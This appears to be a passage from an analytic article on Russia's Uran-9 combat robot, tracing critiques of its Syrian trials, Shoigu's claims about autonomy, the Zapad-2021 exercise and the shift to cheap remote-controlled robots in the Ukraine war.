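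Several articles cite an analysis by BAE Systems, a British arms company, as a second negative assessment. Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* describes it as an internal report on the robot's effectiveness in Syria. Defence Blog's *BAE Systems criticizes Russia's modern unmanned ground vehicle* refers to "detailed reports", and Kohanets's *From Hype to Humiliation* lists it among "external assessments". If BAE had studied the trials independently, its analysis would be important support for Anisimov.

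It almost certainly had not. The analysis consists of a few lines in *Robotic Combat Developments* (Tanner, 2019), a set of conference slides by Buck Tanner, the company's chief engineer for combat vehicles. The slides contain no test data. Their wording closely follows The National Interest's article, first published three months earlier, including the claim that the sensors could not spot enemies "beyond 1.25 miles". They also repeat the article's probable misreading of the cannon's stoppages as delays after a command to fire. Overt Defense credits a BAE analyst with Anisimov's estimate that such robots needed another 10 to 15 years.

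## Lessons about autonomy and the claims made after 2018

Anisimov blamed the Uran-9's failures on both its design and weaknesses common to ground robots worldwide. In the longer account of the paper that Bendett published, he named four of these weaknesses: little autonomy, reliance on people for most of the work of command and maintenance, short communication range, and trouble distinguishing friend from foe.

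Anisimov concluded that military robots would be unable to take an effective part in combat for another 10 to 15 years, or until 2028 at the earliest. They could, however, help troops storm fixed, well-defended positions. Even there, he wanted each robot to make a single attack, which Bendett calls, in effect, a kamikaze role. Anisimov wanted a repair crew nearby and said a robot should never go alone, because a breakdown would then endanger the whole mission.

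The exception makes sense given what went wrong in Syria. A bunker doesn't move, so an operator with a poor picture has time to find it, and a commander can establish in advance that the people inside are enemies. The radio link also has to last for only one attack rather than a whole day of street fighting.

### How autonomy could help

Anisimov's paper proposed secure communication channels, small navigation systems that work without satellites, better sensors and data processing, and automated command and control. A secure channel helps against jamming, but it may still fail behind a row of houses. With some autonomy, a robot that lost its signal could drive back the way it came until the link returned, or continue to a preset point and wait there.

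To do this, it would have to know its position without satellite navigation, which an enemy can also jam. It would also need sensors good enough for it to avoid walls, ditches and wreckage. Autonomy could also reduce the load on a working link, since telling a robot to go to a particular corner takes far less data than steering it there by live video.

RAND points out, however, that putting enough processing power for autonomy on the robot makes it more expensive and complex, while doing the computing elsewhere makes it dependent on its communications link again.

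Driving back to safety is also much easier than continuing to fight. A robot that kept shooting without its operator would have to recognise its own side's soldiers, a problem Anisimov had listed as unsolved.

*Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021) summarises a 2019 article by the Russian military authors Dul'nev and V. V. Korablin in which only a human, working by remote control, could decide to open fire. Similarly, a Russian control system called Unikum could direct ten robots at once, assign them roles and search for targets, but an operator was responsible for attacking those targets.

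This described practice in 2019, not a permanent rule. In another article that year, Dul'nev and others envisaged "intelligent" robots that would organise their own actions in battle, leaving the human only "passive control". In 2020 Dul'nev and others expected artificial intelligence (AI) to protect robots from malware and false commands, such as an order to self-destruct. Thomas judged in February 2021 that full autonomy was still a goal for Russia and that its robots had not achieved it.

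### Adoption and the first unit

In January 2019, nine months after Anisimov's talk, Russian state media reported that the army had adopted the Uran-9. *Russia’s Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway* (Keller, 2019) attributes the announcement to Vladimir Dmitriev, general director of the arms maker Kalashnikov, which Keller names as the robot's developer. Keller acknowledged that the upgrades reported the previous September might have fixed the problems, but plainly doubted it. Dmitriev's reported remarks included no new test results.

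The adoption did not put the Uran-9 into regular use. More than two years later, on 9 April 2021, the ministry was still planning its first unit of strike robots, its term for armed ground robots. Vasily Tonkoshurov, chief of the army's main staff, told Shoigu the unit would operate five Uran-9 systems, or 20 vehicles, according to TASS's *Russian Army to set up first military unit armed with strike robots*. The ministry was also setting up an experimental unit at one of its research centres to work out tactics, and the centre would later train operators.

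Shoigu received Tonkoshurov's report while visiting 766 UPTK in Nakhabino. The Jamestown Foundation writes that he confirmed the plan and explained the experimental unit, but TASS attributes that explanation to the ministry. TASS's *Russia’s top brass to continue work on expanding family of combat robots* quotes him as saying that the troops "undoubtedly" needed robots already and that the ministry would develop more kinds, including mine-clearing, chemical-reconnaissance and underwater models. Vladimir Karnozov, reporting from Moscow for Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, also quotes him claiming "some serious progress", but quotes nothing from him about the faults found in Syria.

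*Extensive Trials During ZAPAD-21* (Douro, 2021) reports that the ministry received the 20 robots that month, in five systems of four robots and a command truck each. The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless warned against mistaking the unit for a breakthrough. Russian robots still relied on radio, which an enemy could jam, while American developers also used fibre-optic cable.

In an interview published on 1 October 2021, General Oleg Salyukov, who commanded Russia's ground forces, said they would introduce the Uran-9 into service, hold further trials with troops throughout 2022, and then decide how many to buy. His account made the 2019 adoption look even less final. Dmitriev may have been describing a narrower formal approval in 2019, or may have spoken too soon.

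### Robots "capable of fighting on their own"

Shoigu made his boldest claim about robots on 21 May 2021, at an educational event called New Knowledge. He said that combat robots were no longer just experimental and had entered serial production. They could appear in science-fiction films, he said, "as they are capable of fighting on their own", according to TASS's translation, carried by the Georgian business news site BM.ge. The Turkish agency Anadolu translated the last part as "when they are able to fight autonomously", according to Yeni Şafak's *Russia launches mass production of combat robots* (2021). That version is more ambiguous, but the article's subheading also describes the robots as autonomous.

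Shoigu did not name a model in these reports. The obvious candidate was the Uran-9, the armed robot he had inspected at the factory six weeks earlier. If "on their own" meant without an operator, the claim was false for the Uran-9, because its commander still decided whether to fire. He may have meant only that the robots had no crew aboard, which was true, but the robots tested in Syria had no crew aboard either.

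Russia had a more autonomous ground robot, the Marker, which navigated using cameras and software. But *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (Bendett, 2024) lists it as a research prototype, so it does not fit Shoigu's statement about serial production. Karnozov's April report also placed the main benefits of AI in the "not-so-distant future".

On 6 August Shoigu told workers at the Krasmash factory in Krasnoyarsk that combat robots, once seen only in science-fiction films, were "a new reality", and that the ministry had set up a robotics centre because of them, according to Interfax's *Drones, combat robots evolve into serious weapon*. He did not repeat the claim about robots fighting on their own.

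### Were the faults from Syria fixed?

On 26 August 2021, in the broadcast in which he admitted the earlier lack of combat drones, Shoigu said that "all problems" found with weapons in Syria "were rooted out". The wording is TASS's paraphrase, not a direct quotation. TASS also credits the result to the Army 2021 forum, which is odd because weapons would hardly be repaired at an arms exhibition. The summary or translation may have omitted something.

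The claim covered Russian weapons in general. TASS gives the example of the altitude and range of army aircraft exposed to mobile air defences, and does not connect the claim to the Uran-9's radio link, sights or cannon. Applying the claim to the robot is therefore an inference, and Shoigu is not reported to have made it.

Shoigu was more specific in his quoted remarks about robots. He said that there were "already dozens of combat strike robots" and that their weapons worked at up to five kilometres. The number is plausible if he was counting the 20 Uran-9s together with smaller models. But weapon range is separate from the most important fault in Syria, which was the limited distance from which operators could control the robot.

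### Weapon range and control range at Zapad-2021

On 13 September 2021, during the Russian-Belarusian exercise Zapad-2021, the ministry announced that Uran-9s had operated inside regular formations for the first time, at the Mulino proving ground in Russia. The robots had destroyed mock targets 3,000 to 5,000 metres away and covered infantry as it moved, according to TASS (2021).

The ministry listed the robot's missiles, rocket flamethrowers, cannon and machine guns together, as if all of them had reached those distances. The flamethrower rockets cannot fly that far, so the figure must refer mainly to the Ataka missiles, which already had that range. A hit at five kilometres was evidence of a better robot only if its operators had found and identified the target themselves, which in Syria they could do only up to two kilometres away. At Mulino, in an exercise Bendett calls a "scripted drill",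 they may have had better sights, but they may also have known where the targets were.

The control range was much shorter than the weapon range. Douro reports that operators ran the Uran-9s from 1.5 kilometres away, three to five times the 300 to 500 metres to which buildings had limited them in Syria but only half of what the designers intended. The longer range might reflect a better radio or just fewer buildings, and only a trial in a town could show which. Douro gives no count of lost signals, and the accounts of the exercise do not establish whether the cannon could now fire on the move.

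Shoigu reviewed the exercise on 6 October. He said that "remote-controlled tracked robots performed quite well" against enemy troops in urban conditions, according to TASS's *Attack robots were used during Zapad-2021 exercise first time* (2021). He was almost certainly referring to the Platforma-M, a smaller armed robot, and not to the urban test that the Uran-9 needed, because the sentence comes straight after one about the Platforma-M near Kaliningrad. He said separately that the Uran-9 and the Nerekhta had operated at Mulino, but didn't say how well they did.

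In May, Shoigu had claimed that the robots fought on their own. Less than five months later, he undercut that claim by calling them remote-controlled, apparently without explaining the change.

Some Russian analysts were already sceptical. Bendett cites an article from January 2021 arguing that robots like the Uran-9 were suited only to reconnaissance or low-intensity conflict, because artillery would "annihilate" them in a battle between large armoured forces.

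### Ground robots in Ukraine

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the year of the planned trials. No verified evidence shows that the Uran-9 has fought there. Bendett found in mid-2024 that Russia had neither deployed nor tested it in the war. Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet* (2026), which summarises research by the Kyiv think tank StateWatch, still describes it as unseen at the front. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, also reports no verified combat use. Ukraine has an interest in mocking Russian weapons, but Bendett, who works in the United States, reached the same conclusion. Drones also film the front so heavily that Russia would struggle to keep a ten-tonne robot there secret for long.

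Those drones help to explain its absence. Both armies use large numbers of FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target through a live video feed. Bendett says they can quickly find and destroy almost any vehicle within 10 to 15 kilometres of the line of contact. The screens and cages that protect crewed tanks may hinder a remotely controlled robot, because its operator depends on its cameras. The ministry also had no clear plan for dealing with the loss of such robots in battle or for recovering damaged ones.

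Russia instead uses small, cheap robots. StateWatch identified 32 Russian models, at least 20 of them documented in combat, and named the Kuryer ("Courier"), Varan, Impuls and Omich as the most widespread. The Kuryer began as a volunteer project outside the ministry. Its basic version cost about $11,000 in 2024, according to Bendett, compared with a reported $70,000 for the ministry's Platforma-M.

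The Kuryer is a tracked platform that carries up to 200 kilograms. *Russia shows more applications of Kuryer UGV* (Fiorenza, 2026) describes it hauling supplies, laying mines and carrying a machine gun, a mortar or a North Korean rocket launcher. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, writes that experience with the Uran robots in Syria informed models such as the Kuryer, but gives no details. The volunteers' design has little in common with the Uran-9 beyond tracks and remote control. The clearest lesson the volunteers could have drawn from Syria was to build an expendable robot.

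Armed Kuryers have had mixed results. In April 2024 a Russian soldier described several of them surprising Ukrainian troops in their trenches and causing casualties. Bendett notes that footage from 29 March, possibly of the same attack, shows Ukrainian FPV drones destroying several Kuryers.

A person still controls these robots. The Kuryer's operator watches through its camera and sends commands from three to ten kilometres away, according to Defence Blog. That is a clear advance on the Uran-9, but radio remains the weakest point because jamming easily interrupts it. Developers have turned to relays and fibre-optic cable, and internal Russian documents that StateWatch reviewed describe control through the American satellite service Starlink as stable. Russia has made more progress on better links, the first of Anisimov's remedies, than on autonomy. Bendett attributes the slow progress on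 autonomy partly to how hard it is to gather data to train software for complicated terrain. The documents also report poor thermal cameras, so the operator's view is still a problem.

Andrei Belousov, Shoigu's successor as defense minister, said that industry and volunteers had delivered several hundred ground robots in 2024 and would deliver many more in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). But StateWatch estimated in 2026 that ground robots carried only about 0.2 percent of Russia's military supplies.

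Ukrainian loss figures are harder to use. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally for the entire war was lower, at 3,213 by 23 November. The gap may exist because a hit doesn't always destroy a robot. But both figures come from Ukraine, and they are hard to reconcile with StateWatch's estimate that Russia was building hundreds a year.

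Anisimov's forecast has held up better than most of the official claims, though the war in Ukraine has tested how far it applies. Much of the use of armed robots there falls within his exception for fixed positions, including single-use attacks of the kind he recommended. Russian forces send small tracked robots loaded with mines into dugouts, and in one reported case they packed an old T-55 tank with up to three tonnes of explosives to attack Ukrainian positions, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026).

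Ukraine has gone further by sending robots without soldiers, which Anisimov advised against. RAND's April 2026 article discusses robots that captured a Russian position. In a later attack, 28 armed Ukrainian robots advanced without troops, but Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). One success and one failure do not settle whether robots can now fight effectively by themselves, and the earliest date in Anisimov's forecast is still two years away.

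### What Shoigu has said since

In April 2024, a month before he left the ministry, Shoigu said that the front badly needed robots to evacuate the wounded, as Bendett reports. This was far more modest than the science-fiction machines of 2021, and a small remotely controlled carrier could do the job. He also announced a research and production centre for drones and robots that would bring together companies, laboratories and design bureaus.

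As secretary of the Security Council, Shoigu has more recently discussed AI as a political threat. In a June 2026 column for the newspaper Izvestia, he wrote that people seeking to overthrow governments saw AI as a way to collect data, find the weaknesses of ruling elites and target propaganda, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. In November he warned that states that rely on Western digital technology could lose their sovereignty in critical areas of government and the economy, RIA Novosti reported.
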